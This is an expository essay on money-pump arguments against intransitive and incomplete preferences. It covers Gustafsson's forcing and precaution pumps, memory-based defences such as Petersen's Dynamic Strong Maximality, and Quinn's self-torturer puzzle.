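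Suppose it is the preference for known-red. She starts with a known-red ticket that carries a small penalty. She can accept a second small penalty to avoid hearing whether the balls match. If she declines, she will hear and can then swap her ticket for a mystery-red one. The first penalty makes her prefer mystery-red at that point even if the news alone would leave her indifferent between the red tickets.

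She foresees that she would swap, whatever the news. Right now, she prefers a known-red ticket with two small penalties to a mystery-red ticket. So she pays not to hear the news, although she could have heard it and kept her ticket for free. This requires only news that will reach her unless she pays to avoid it and a later chance to switch, so again no trader is needed.

The proof is a shorter version of the one for the Upfront Money Pump. If hearing the news were rational, she would reach the later choice without having made a mistake, so she would choose rationally there and swap. She can foresee that, and she would rather pay than end up with mystery-red, so hearing the news is not rational.

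Elga and Gustafsson discuss several earlier arguments. One relied on the stronger form of backward induction, another dealt only with naive choosers, and a third assumed that the agent's preferences satisfied a further set of axioms. Their own argument does assume that the agent, once she has learned something, ignores the possibilities it rules out, and that her preferences for the prizes themselves don't change. They use a slightly different series of choices to show that myopic and naive choosers lose out too. They acknowledge that inferring irrationality from such losses would still require answering the many objections to that inference and showing that agents who don't care about ambiguity can avoid these losses.

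An agent needs very little foresight to lose value in this way. In winter, the gardener has to predict what she would do in spring, which requires knowing what she would do in autumn. The ticket holder has to predict only her next choice, at a point she could reach without acting irrationally. An agent that could not rely on such a prediction would have trouble carrying out a two-step plan.

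## The option to decline

The gardener who fixes her bed in winter could have saved her hour by leaving the bed alone all year, and the coffee drinker could keep her cup by refusing every trade. So every pump needs the easily overlooked premise that an agent must take an available option if she prefers it to what she has.

### When rationality requires a yes

Gustafsson classifies pumps by what rationality requires of the agent at each step. The distinction between forcing and non-forcing pumps comes from a 2010 paper he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza.

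- A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step.
- It is permitting if rationality permits her to go along at every step.
- It is non-prohibiting if rationality prohibits her from going along at no step.
- It is non-forcing if it is non-prohibiting and rationality does not require her to go along at some step.

"Permitting" and "non-prohibiting" differ only if a choice can be neither rationally permitted nor prohibited. Someone might say this about a choice between two things the agent can't compare.

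A trader wants a forcing pump because an agent who is free to refuse may stop halfway and leave him with an unwanted swap. That reason disappears when there is no trader. If the gardener is free to waste three hours but doesn't have to, she will probably waste them in some years, and nobody else's plans depend on which years those are. The philosophical argument still needs a forcing pump because the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability rules out only preferences that force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. Pumps built on preferential gaps therefore need extra work to meet this condition.

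Suppose the bed is at B, the gardener can spend an hour moving it to A, and no other choice will follow. Her preference is supposed to take account of everything she cares about, including the hour and any embarrassment at going in circles. If she still prefers A, she has no further reason to choose B, and Gustafsson concludes that choosing it would be irrational. This argument is much weaker if "prefers" means only that she finds A more attractive, since people often have good reasons not to choose the more attractive option.

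### Refusing to pay

An agent with cyclic preferences might accept every free swap and refuse any swap with a price. She could then go round the cycle repeatedly without losing anything.

Gustafsson rules this out with a general form of the requirement he applied to the coffee drinker, which he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. If an agent prefers X to Y, there is a souring of X, written X−, that she likes less than X but still prefers to Y (X ≻ X− ≻ Y). The souring need not be a loss of money and could be a chipped mug or a minute's wait, provided she cares about it.

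The size of the payment does not matter to the argument. Gustafsson agrees with the philosopher Frederic Schick that paying anything for what you could have kept for free is enough. Dougherty's ice-cream seller is a kindly old man who lets customers decide how small a fee to pay, but his customer still ends up with less money and nothing to show for it.

A seller can lower a fee until the customer will pay it, but the time needed to move a flower bed isn't negotiable. Suppose the gardener would spend up to 90 minutes moving the bed from A to C, up to 120 minutes moving it from C to B, and up to 40 minutes moving it from B to A. Each move takes an hour, so she moves the bed to C, then to B, and stops. If time already spent doesn't change how much more she will spend, she completes the circle only if each move takes no more than 40 minutes. A wheelbarrow that cut each move to half an hour would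 let her do so.

Unidimensional Continuity implies that the agent would accept some price, but the price she actually faces may be too high. That is enough for Gustafsson, who needs only a possible pump, but many cyclic preferences will never lead to a loss because they are too weak to act on.

### Three policies of refusal

In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), Schick argued that an agent need not value a series of deals by valuing each one separately. The coffee drinker can consider the three trades as a package. Together they leave her with the cup she started with and less money, so she has good reason to decline them.

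But the trader never offers her the package. If she reaches the last trade, she has to choose between B and A−, and she prefers A−. The package gives her a reason to refuse only if she minds having missed the free cup, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to mind that.

An agent could also refuse to trade once she notices the pattern. Levy reports Schick's suggestion that Mr. S. may "get the drift" after two trades and do no more business with the department head. This saves him from paying to return to where he began. But he has already paid $50 and is left with the full professorship, which he likes less than the assistant professorship he started with, even without counting the money.

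The gardener could follow a similar rule and never return the bed to a position it has already occupied. She would then stop at B after two hours of work, although she prefers A, where the bed started. So the rule keeps her from working at a loss to put the bed back where it was, but she can still end up with a position she likes less. It would not help in the year when she pays to fix the bed in place, since the bed never moves.

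A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that Gustafsson seems to give his agents no memory. His agents can remember everything, but under Decision-Tree Separability, the options they have lost can't affect what they should choose now. Someone who rejects that principle could let memory affect the choice, for instance by refusing a trade because of an earlier resolution.

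The bluntest policy is never to trade. It defeats any pump that starts from something the agent can keep, but it can also rule out very valuable trades. Suppose the gardener's bed starts in a fourth position, D, under a leaking gutter, and she prefers A, B and C to D. She would work ten hours to have it in any of those positions, and moving it would take only one. If she never moves it, she avoids losing three hours to a circle of moves but misses an improvement worth nine.

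A rule that allowed only one move would get the bed out from under the gutter, but wherever she put it, she would prefer another position and have to refuse it. She can avoid pumps without giving up much only if her rule can distinguish the moves that lead out of D from those that lead round the circle.

*On Money Pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and adds a requirement of "maximal opportunism", roughly that the agent does not pass up available gains. The paper shows that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions, so an agent can do both without having orderly preferences.

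To get closer to expected utility theory, Cubitt and Sugden add two conditions to maximal opportunism. Together these imply that the agent chooses as if from a single ranking and obeys the sure-thing principle, which is roughly that if you would choose X over Y whether or not some event happens, you should choose X over Y before you know. So an agent that wants only to avoid being pumped can do so without orderly preferences. Gustafsson's conclusion depends on premises about how an agent should choose at each step, including that the agent must take what it prefers.

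### Circles with ties in them

*Money pumping*, a forum post defending expected utility theory, describes a pump as a series of trades that are all "indifferent or advantageous" to the agent, so that she will accept them. But an agent who is indifferent to a trade can decline it as reasonably as she can accept it.

Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about her sugar intake and cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump (A) and two (B), and between two and three (C), but she still prefers three to one. These preferences contain no strict cycle, but they are intransitive, because she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, but does not like A at least as much as C. She would trade A for C, but she has no reason to trade C for B, or to pay to trade B for A.

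A trader can try to repair the pump by paying the agent small bonuses. He charges her 10p to move from one lump of sugar to three, then pays her a penny to accept two and another penny to accept one. She gains by her own standards at every step, but ends up with her original cup and 8p less.

Gustafsson gets a strict cycle by souring the options:

1. She prefers C to A, so there is a soured C− that she still prefers to A.
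2. She is indifferent between B and C, so she prefers B to C−. She must do so by some margin, so there is a B− that she also prefers to C−.
3. She is indifferent between A and B, so she prefers A to B−.

Therefore C− ≻ A ≻ B− ≻ C−, and the Upfront Money Pump works on these three options.

This repair assumes that any souring breaks a tie. That assumption is a special case of transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity may doubt it too. Gustafsson considers a person who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remains indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar, although she prefers the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. Calling her irrational because the dollar should have broken the tie would beg the question. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists when one option is soured behaves like a preferential gap, so a variant of his pump for gaps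 applies to her.

He had also published a repair in 2010 that replaces the options with gambles and doesn't rely on breaking ties. Suppose a café offers the coffee drinker three vouchers, and a spinner with three colours determines how many lumps she gets.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Voucher 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Voucher 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

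On red she prefers voucher 1 to voucher 2, because it gives her three lumps instead of one. On blue and green the cups differ by a single lump, so she is indifferent. Under a dominance principle, she should prefer a gamble that is at least as good as the alternative whatever happens and better in some event that has a chance of happening, so she should prefer voucher 1. By the same reasoning she should prefer 2 to 3 (because of green) and 3 to 1 (because of blue). Her preferences over vouchers form a strict cycle, although her preferences over cups do not.

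If the three colours are equally likely, each voucher gives her a one in three chance of each cup, yet she would still pay to swap one voucher for another. That looks foolish, but someone who sees nothing wrong with her coffee preferences could argue instead that the dominance principle fails for agents with preferences like these.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin accepts the principle but finds two limits to its use. The first, described in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), is that the agent may not believe that every event has a chance of happening. A theorist can't make the coffee drinker trust a spinner, even a fair one. If she is sure it will never stop on red, she no longer has a reason to prefer voucher 1 to voucher 2, and the cycle breaks.

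His second objection is that preferences may depend on the event. A rock climber doesn't know whether his physical ability next year will be excellent, mediocre or fair. He will find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull if it is excellent, and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, which is about 750 metres lower, only if his ability is fair, and even then he will be indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. Gambles that depend on his ability therefore give him only one of the three strict preferences needed for a cycle among three options.

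Letting a spinner decide the climb does not remove the problem, since the climber would still be unsure of his ability whichever colour came up. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but restricted in scope. That seems right, because even if a pump works on the coffee drinker, we can't infer anything from it about a climber whose preferences have a different structure.

Ties protect the gardener from some losses, because she won't spend an hour moving a bed to a position she likes no better. But everyday convenience can provide the small bonuses that break a tie. Suppose she keeps a heavy pot on her terrace and can't see any difference in light between neighbouring spots, though the far end is clearly sunnier than the near end. She spends ten minutes hauling the pot from the near end to the far end. The next time she sweeps, she leaves it in the middle because that saves her a few seconds.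 After another sweep, it is back at the near end. She has lost almost ten minutes, and the cycle can repeat if she hauls the pot to the far end again.

### When there is no offer to refuse

In a passage that Levy quotes, the philosopher David Lewis says that if you see a swindling bettor coming, "you can refuse to do business with him". You lose little by refusing, since you can still deal with everyone else. The gardener can't protect herself this way, because there is no suspicious stranger to help her tell whether moving the bed to C will start a pointless circle or let her escape the leaking gutter.

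Levy also discusses a 2013 paper in which Gustafsson removes the offers. Mr. S. chooses one of the three jobs, so he has no trades to decline, but he still prefers another job to whichever he takes.

Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and home to Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly to him only when the alternative is mountaineering. When offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured. One could say that Maurice's preferences aren't really cyclic, because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home in peace. Levy agrees that some such differences should not count, but argues that even someone whose preferences are really cyclic could judge the three-way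 choice differently from the pairs.

This is a good reply to the charge that Mr. S. is bound to be dissatisfied. It is less useful to the gardener, because a sensible choice among three positions won't help if she only ever compares the bed's current position with one other.

When nobody is making offers, doing nothing can also have consequences. Suppose the bed is full of strawberries, which spread by runners. If the gardener leaves them alone, they will have moved from A to B by next summer. To keep them at A, she must spend an hour cutting runners. She would rather lose the hour and keep A than end up with B, so she cuts them. She has not pumped herself, because she could not have kept A without doing that work.

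In the leaking gutter case, however, she has good reason to move the bed from D, so a policy of never moving it is a poor defence. She could still stop at A after one hour. If she goes on to C, B and back to A, she wastes three more hours returning the bed to where it already was.

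## Incomplete preferences and sequences of permissible choices

The gardener loses her hours because she prefers each move to leaving the bed where it is. An agent can also lose value through steps she has no preference for or against. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, where it seems reasonable not to rank either at least as high as the other. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer at $100,000 a year (A) or a clarinettist (B). She prefers A to the same law post at $99,000 (A−), but has no ranking between B and either law post.

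Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if you were to compare them, much as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store. So a graduate who has never thought about law and music doesn't necessarily have a gap between them. She has one if she would still rank neither at least as high as the other after comparing them.

### Passing up the better post

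Suppose a law firm holds its $100,000 job for her until June. If she turns it down, she will choose in September between a place in an orchestra and the same law job at $99,000. She knows all this in advance. She turns the job down in June and takes it in September, so she earns $1,000 a year less than if she had accepted it in June.

Neither choice went against a preference. In June she passed up A for a later choice that could give her B, and she doesn't prefer A to B. In September she chose between two options with a gap between them. Gustafsson calls this set-up the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who published it in 1997.

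The firm saves $1,000 a year here, although it didn't plan the series. If late starters instead got the same salary and a longer commute, nobody would gain, and the loss would be self-pumping in the strict sense.

The pump is non-forcing because she could have chosen the orchestra in September. She would then have ended up with B instead of A, and she doesn't consider that a loss.

She would avoid the loss if rationality required her to choose the orchestra in September. Under forward induction, it does. She would assume that her choice in June was rational, which it was only if she was going to choose the orchestra. Gustafsson rejects this reasoning because the $100,000 post is gone by September, and he regards it as a sunk cost. Under Decision-Tree Separability, only her remaining options, A− and B, should matter to her.

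### Blaming the choice in June

To build a forcing pump, Gustafsson first argues that it was irrational for the graduate to let the $100,000 post go in June, whatever she did afterwards. He calls the general principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose X− is a souring of X, you prefer X to X−, and you do not prefer Y to X−. If you know that you can either take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y, then under this principle rationality requires you to take X now.

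He derives the principle from Decision-Tree Separability and three further premises:

- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: knowingly passing up X and then choosing X− is an irrational sequence of choices.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition: if your beliefs and preferences are in order and you make an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices was irrational.
- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational now can depend on what you expect to choose later, but not on what you will in fact choose.

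Suppose the graduate's preferences are rational, and she passes up A and then takes A−. The sequence is irrational, so one of the two choices must have been irrational. It can't have been the September choice, because she didn't prefer B to A−, so it must have been the June choice. But whether she was irrational in June can't depend on what she did in September. So passing up A was irrational even if she then chose B.

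Gustafsson adds that she would have reason to regret her choice in June rather than the one in September. In June she turned down something she prefers to what she got, while in September she turned down only the orchestra, which she doesn't prefer to what she got. In his 2016 paper he held that her choice in June would be irrational only if she went on to take A−. He later gave up that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

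He also offers a more general rule, precautionary backward induction. It forbids choosing one option over another if the first could rationally lead to something you like less than something the second could rationally lead to, and the second carries no such risk relative to the first.

A graduate who takes precautions is safe from the Single-Souring pump, but Gustafsson has a variation in which caution doesn't help. Let B− be the same orchestra place at $1,000 less a year, and suppose she has a gap between B− and A. Two recruitment fairs fall on the same day in June:

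| Fair | Law post on offer | Orchestra place on offer |
|---|---|---|
| North | A− | B |
| South | A | B− |

If she goes north, she may choose A− when she could have had A in the south. If she goes south, she may choose B− when she could have had B in the north. Each fair carries a risk that she would avoid by going to the other, so precautionary backward induction rules out neither.

Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump. He doesn't think a trader could rely on it, but two fairs can easily clash without a trader arranging it. She may then end up with the worse version of either career, though nothing forces her to.

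### The Precaution Money Pump

In Gustafsson's forcing pump, the graduate's caution works against her. The pump requires one more souring, a law post at $98,000 (A−−), and a gap between each law post and each orchestra place in the example.

Those gaps depend on a premise he calls Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity: if a gap survives when one side gets slightly worse, it also survives some worsening of the other side. He argues that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should affect both sides alike. A gap between existing and never existing might be an exception, since it is hard to see how never existing could get slightly worse. He replies that we can set such cases aside by considering only outcomes that someone could face in a decision.

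Suppose the graduate has an offer for the $100,000 job next year. The firm is willing to sign a binding contract with her early, but at a lower salary.

| Season | What she can take | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | A−: a binding contract at $99,000 | She still holds the $100,000 offer |
| Spring | A−−: a binding contract at $98,000 | She still holds the $100,000 offer |
| Summer | B: an orchestra place | She still holds the $100,000 offer |
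| Autumn | A, or B−: the orchestra place at $1,000 less | There is nothing more to decline |

She works backward from the autumn:

1. In autumn she has a gap between A and B−, so she might choose either.
2. In summer she can take B or wait. Waiting might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. Precaution tells her to take B.
3. In spring her choice is therefore between A−− and B. She has a gap between them, so she might choose either.
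4. In winter she can take A− or wait. Waiting might leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. Precaution tells her to sign at $99,000.

She signs, and earns $1,000 a year less than she would have by doing nothing until autumn and then keeping her offer.

Unlike the gardener's year, this series might continue after a rational choice, since she may wait in spring without making a mistake. But Gustafsson can still avoid assuming that she trusts herself after an irrational choice. If she could reach autumn without an irrational choice, step 2 would show that turning down B in summer was irrational, a contradiction. If she could reach summer without one, she would take B there, and steps 3 and 4 would show that waiting in winter was irrational, which is also a contradiction. The last possibility is that she could rationally reach spring but not summer.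 She would then take A−− in spring, so waiting in winter would get her $98,000 instead of $99,000. Waiting in winter is therefore irrational in every case.

If small differences in money never give the agent a preference between options it can't rank, the loss can also grow. Gustafsson adds more rounds to the front of the series, so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid them all.

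### What if she just waits?

Suppose the graduate ignores all this and keeps her offer. In winter and spring she turns down contracts she likes less than A. She turns down B in summer and B− in autumn, neither of which she prefers to A. She ends up with the $100,000 post and never acts against a preference. She could also take the orchestra place in summer without acting against a preference or ending up with anything worse than A.

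This is an important difference from the gardener, whose preferences would have led her to move the bed if she hadn't paid to fix it in place. The graduate's preferences give her no reason to predict that she will take the worse orchestra place in autumn. She gives up $1,000 a year only because they permit that choice.

Precaution makes sense for someone who expects to choose at random in autumn, but Gustafsson's principle also applies to someone who doesn't. Suppose that in June the graduate is certain she would choose the orchestra in September. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution still requires her to take the law post. If the firm had no late opening, she would be free to decline that post and become a clarinettist, since she doesn't prefer law. So under this principle, a $99,000 post that she is sure she would turn down makes it irrational for her to pursue music.

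Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she believes, so it is just as good if she is certain. He suspects that people find the result puzzling because they think it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual way of breaking ties, a view that conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

Someone who wants to keep Separability can reject Rational Decomposition instead. Gustafsson reports a counter-example from Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. Suppose one of the graduate's rankings puts music first, then A, then A−, while the other puts A first, then A−, then music. She may pass up A in June on the first ranking and take A− in September on the second. But both rankings put A above A−, so the sequence is irrational even though neither choice is irrational on its own.

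Gustafsson objects that this treats her as a myopic chooser. Rabinowicz suggested supposing that in June she is wrongly confident that she will choose music. Gustafsson then appeals to his main reason for Rational Decomposition, that a requirement she breaks at no particular moment can't guide her away from breaking it. This seems too hasty, because in June she can plan to let the post go and join the orchestra, and in September she can remember that plan. But he can fairly say that if it would be irrational for her to abandon the plan in September, her rationality at that point depends on more than the options still open to her, contrary to Separability.

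The two rankings also help to explain the distinction in Gustafsson's 2016 paper between incomplete and indeterminate preferences. If the graduate's preferences are incomplete, she has no ranking of law and music, and neither of her choices need have gone against her preferences. If they are indeterminate, she does rank the two, but there is no settled fact about how. In that case one of her choices must have gone against her preferences, though we can't say which. If she prefers B to A−, she was wrong to choose A− in September. If she doesn't, then A beats everything she could have had in September, and she was wrong to pass it up in June.

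Gustafsson argued in that paper that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He thought it succeeds if they must be complete but may be indeterminate. His book again relies on completeness to argue for other parts of expected utility theory, so his case for those parts is weaker if the Precaution Money Pump fails.

Other arguments against gaps don't involve a series of choices. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) show that gaps conflict with combinations of plausible principles for ranking lotteries. But Lederman responds by giving up one of the principles and keeping the gaps.

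### A rule that remembers

The graduate can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. In September she remembers turning down the post at $100,000, so she won't take it for $99,000, and she joins the orchestra.

The rule also protects her in the longer series. If she turned down $99,000 in winter, she won't accept $98,000 in spring. If she turned down the full-pay orchestra place in summer, she won't take the worse one in autumn. Waiting can then lead only to A or B. If she couldn't rationally reach any other outcome by waiting, she should wait under precautionary backward induction, because signing gets her less than A and waiting can't get her anything worse than A−.

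The rule never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which choices are coming, and she can predict what she would do. Suppose it did. She would be choosing between Y and Z, preferring Y, and the rule would forbid Y because she had turned down X, which she prefers to Y. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. So when she was offered X, she would have seen that everything ahead of her was worse and taken it.

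The gardener can't rely on this proof because her preferences form a cycle. Suppose she has moved her bed from A to C. She prefers B to C, but the rule forbids her to move the bed to B because she prefers A to B. Following the rule therefore saves her hours, but only by making her act against a preference.

The rule can also cause trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose the graduate turns down the law post at $100,000 in June, and the orchestra folds in August. In September she has to choose between the same post at $99,000 and unemployment. She would much rather have the job, but the rule forbids her to take it because she turned it down at the higher salary.

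### When the rule is enough

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) contains a formal version that avoids this problem by using memory only to break ties. Petersen was defending Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that would willingly shut down. The proposal relies on preferential gaps, and critics had argued that agents with such gaps would follow dominated plans.

Petersen calls the rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent discards any plan whose outcome she likes less than another available plan's, then any plan she regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. If several plans remain, she avoids those that were strictly dominated earlier. The graduate would therefore take the $99,000 post if her only alternative was unemployment, but not if she could join the orchestra.

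The main condition is that the agent's preferences contain no circle of "at least as good" comparisons that includes a strict preference. The graduate meets this condition, but the gardener and the coffee drinker who cares only about taste do not. Petersen also assumes fixed preferences and a finite decision tree.

What follows depends on how the agent chooses and whether chance plays a part:

- When chance plays no part, even a myopic chooser with no memory is safe from pumps that her preferences would force her through. But she may still lose something by accident, for example by turning down B in summer and taking B− in autumn.
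- When chance plays no part, a naive chooser who follows the rule never ends up with an outcome that was strictly dominated at the start. Any plan she finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable as she carries it out, and any plan she finds acceptable later was already acceptable at the start.
- When chance plays a part, this result still holds for a naive chooser if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.
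- A sophisticated chooser who follows the rule is safe even without that restriction.

For sophisticated choosers, Petersen considers a method from Rabinowicz that doesn't use memory. Whenever the agent might choose either of two options later, she works out the whole problem once for each possibility and then picks the solution she likes best. Petersen proves that this method doesn't always prevent an agent with preference gaps from losing value, but that it does when the memory rule is added.

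These results show that the graduate can keep her gaps, avoid dominated plans and never act against a preference. They don't show that Gustafsson reasoned badly from his premises. In his pump, she signs for $99,000 because a principle of caution requires it, and Petersen's agents don't follow that principle.

### Keeping to a plan when nothing favours leaving it

The graduate could also remember her plan instead of the options she has turned down. Under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, an agent who adopts a plan follows it as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. If the graduate decides in June to let the law post go and join the orchestra, she joins it in September. This policy wouldn't help the gardener, who would prefer to depart from a plan to leave her bed alone. But people do often stick with what they have without preferring it, and Lederman mentions work by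 Mandler that uses incomplete preferences to explain this.

Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach never requires anyone to choose against a preference. He also accepts that the approach would block his argument for precaution, and therefore the Precaution Money Pump, if rationality required people to follow it. But he denies that rationality requires this.

Suppose the graduate planned to keep the $100,000 offer and has turned down the orchestra place (B) in summer. In autumn she can keep the offer or take the worse orchestra place (B−). She didn't prefer her plan to one that ended with B−. Presumably she ruled out B− only because she could have had B, which is no longer available, so it is unclear why taking B− now would be irrational. Taking it would make her decision to turn down B look irrational, but she can no longer change that decision.

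This is a good reply to the claim that the graduate must keep to her plan, but it gives her no reason to abandon the plan. She loses $1,000 only if she takes B−, and she won't take it if she habitually keeps to her plans. For someone who mainly wants to avoid the loss, the habit is equally useful whether it is rationally required or only permitted.

However, the habit alone doesn't refute Gustafsson, because his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what she will do in autumn. To defend her preferences as rational, she must still reject one of his premises. She could reject Separability and say that her plan makes taking B− irrational, or reject Rational Decomposition and say that a sequence can be irrational when none of its steps is. Rejecting Rational Decomposition seems to be the smaller concession, since she can then admit that taking B− would be no mistake on its own, and still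 avoid it.

### What memory costs

Both policies make the graduate's choices depend on her history. Suppose a second graduate has the same preferences but never received the $100,000 offer. In September both can choose between the $99,000 post and the orchestra. The second graduate may choose either, but under the memory rule the first must choose the orchestra because of an offer that neither can now accept. Gustafsson calls this influence of lost options a sunk cost, although here it only decides between options that the graduate can't rank.

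She also has to remember what she has turned down. If her preferences are transitive, she needs to remember only the best option of each kind, here the highest law salary and the best orchestra place. But she loses the protection if she forgets one of them or doesn't recognise a later offer as a worse version of it. An agent with no record of its earlier choices can't use the rule.

Another worry is that the rule gradually turns incomplete preferences into complete ones in practice. After letting the $100,000 post go, the graduate will choose the orchestra over the same post at $99,000 or $98,000, so she behaves as if she preferred music. Petersen calls this the "Trammelling Concern" and replies that we shouldn't confuse the choice she made with the choices that were open to her. A mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction.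 Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have walked to either one.

A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves all the trammelling to the first step. The objection is right about any single run, because her later choices are predictable once she has settled on a plan. But the gap would still show if she could start again several times. She might take either the $100,000 law post or the orchestra place, and she might still take either if the law post paid only $99,000. Someone who was indifferent between the $100,000 post and the orchestra would always choose the orchestra over the $99,000 post.

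Petersen concedes that this defence doesn't carry over directly to options the agent never knew were possible, since she can't have considered them when she made her plan. If her choices involve no chance events and no new options appear, the rule still adds nothing to her preferences. If new options do appear, the rule may lead her to act as if she had filled some of the gaps in her preferences. But Petersen proves that some gaps will remain however many choices she faces, because the number of options she can't compare with one another limits how many gaps can be filled this way.

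## The self-torturer: a thousand steps, each preferred

The graduate's memory rule protects her because her strict preferences don't form a cycle. Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man whose preferences form a very long cycle, although each looks sensible.

The man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and starts at 0. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, and he gets $10,000 each time he does. He can never turn it down. At the start of each week he can try out any settings he likes, but the device then goes back to the setting it was on.

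Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so each advance seems to bring him money with no added pain. But settings further apart feel different, and the highest are so painful that he would gladly give up all his money to return to 0. If he advances every week, he reaches 1,000 after about 19 years, with $10 million and constant pain.

In the story, the payer doesn't benefit from that pain. The offer is the same every week, so nobody has to put the offers in a clever order. The harm comes from the man's preferences and the number of times he acts on them. Quinn thinks most of us resemble him in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

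This is not quite self-pumping. The gardener ended up with the same bed and three fewer hours, but the self-torturer has more money at 1,000 than at any other setting, so his outcome is not a souring of any he could have kept. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), consider that if he could buy his way back, he would return all the money, and even pay some more, to get to 0, where he would be ready to start again. That would be a money pump, but without a way back, we need another account of why he should not end at 1,000.

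### The argument

Combining the versions in Tenenbaum and Raffman and in Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* (2018), we can set out the puzzle like this:

1. At every setting below 1,000, the man prefers going up one setting and stopping there to stopping where he is.
2. He prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.
3. These preferences are rational.
4. He is always able to go up one setting and then stop.
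5. If someone with rational preferences can have either of two things and prefers one of them, he ought to choose it.
6. So he ought to go up every week, and if he always does what he ought, he will end at 1,000.
7. But a rational man who knew all this from the start would not end at 1,000.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that the self-torturer's preferences are rational. Quinn and most later writers deny that the man must always choose what he prefers. A few philosophers use similar series to argue that the relation "better than" can be circular, but the puzzle requires only that the man's preferences be circular.

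One could also deny that ending at 1,000 is irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman attribute roughly this view to Duncan MacIntosh, who sees the bad ending as merely a consequence of how the preferences fit together. They reply that the man also has a view about the series as a whole, since he would never pick the last setting if he could pick any setting directly.

### Looking ahead along the dial

To test whether foresight solves the problem, suppose the man prefers the higher of any two settings if they are at most 300 apart, and the lower if they are further apart. Real preferences would be less tidy, but these fit Quinn's description.

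If refusing an advance ended the offers for good, backward induction would keep him from ending up at 1,000. From any setting between 700 and 999 he would go on to 1,000. At 699 he would stop, because advancing would take him to 1,000, which is 301 settings away and which he likes less than 699. By the same reasoning he would stop at 398 if he got there, but he would already have stopped at 97, with $970,000. The stopping point depends oddly on the length of the dial. If the dial went up only to 903, he would refuse the first $10,000, because he would foresee stopping at 301, which he likes less than 0.

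In Quinn's case, however, the offer comes back every week, as it did with Rabinowicz's persistent trader. Suppose the man will have exactly 1,000 chances to advance. He expects to accept every later offer, so refusing one would only leave him one setting lower at the end. He therefore accepts them all and reaches setting 1,000.

### Is every step worth $10,000?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of the argument, they imagine a trial period in which the self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes each one. He then counts how often he used each description at each setting. For example, he might have chosen "moderately painful" over "slightly painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, because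 he describes the two ends of the dial differently. He should take such a difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he feels no difference when he compares the two. At some point the extra pain he should expect will no longer be worth the money.

A simple argument supports Quinn's critics. If we can put a single value on the pain at each setting, and the pain at 1,000 is worse for the self-torturer than $10 million is good, then at least one of the thousand steps must make him worse off overall. Anyone who agrees with Quinn has to deny that such values exist.

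Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) explains why we might fail to notice the bad step. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson imagines a shepherd with ten hours until nightfall, who needs 15 stones to build a cairn and half an hour to move each one. He can watch television for two and a half hours and still finish, but another half-hour of delay ruins the cairn. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague which delay ruins it, but some delay still does.

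Elson applies this to the dial with a model in which each advance adds 5 units of value in money, and pain subtracts roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Here the man does best at setting 10, and from setting 16 onwards he is worse off than he was at 0. If the values were vaguer, we could not identify the best setting, but we could still say that some advances were mistakes.

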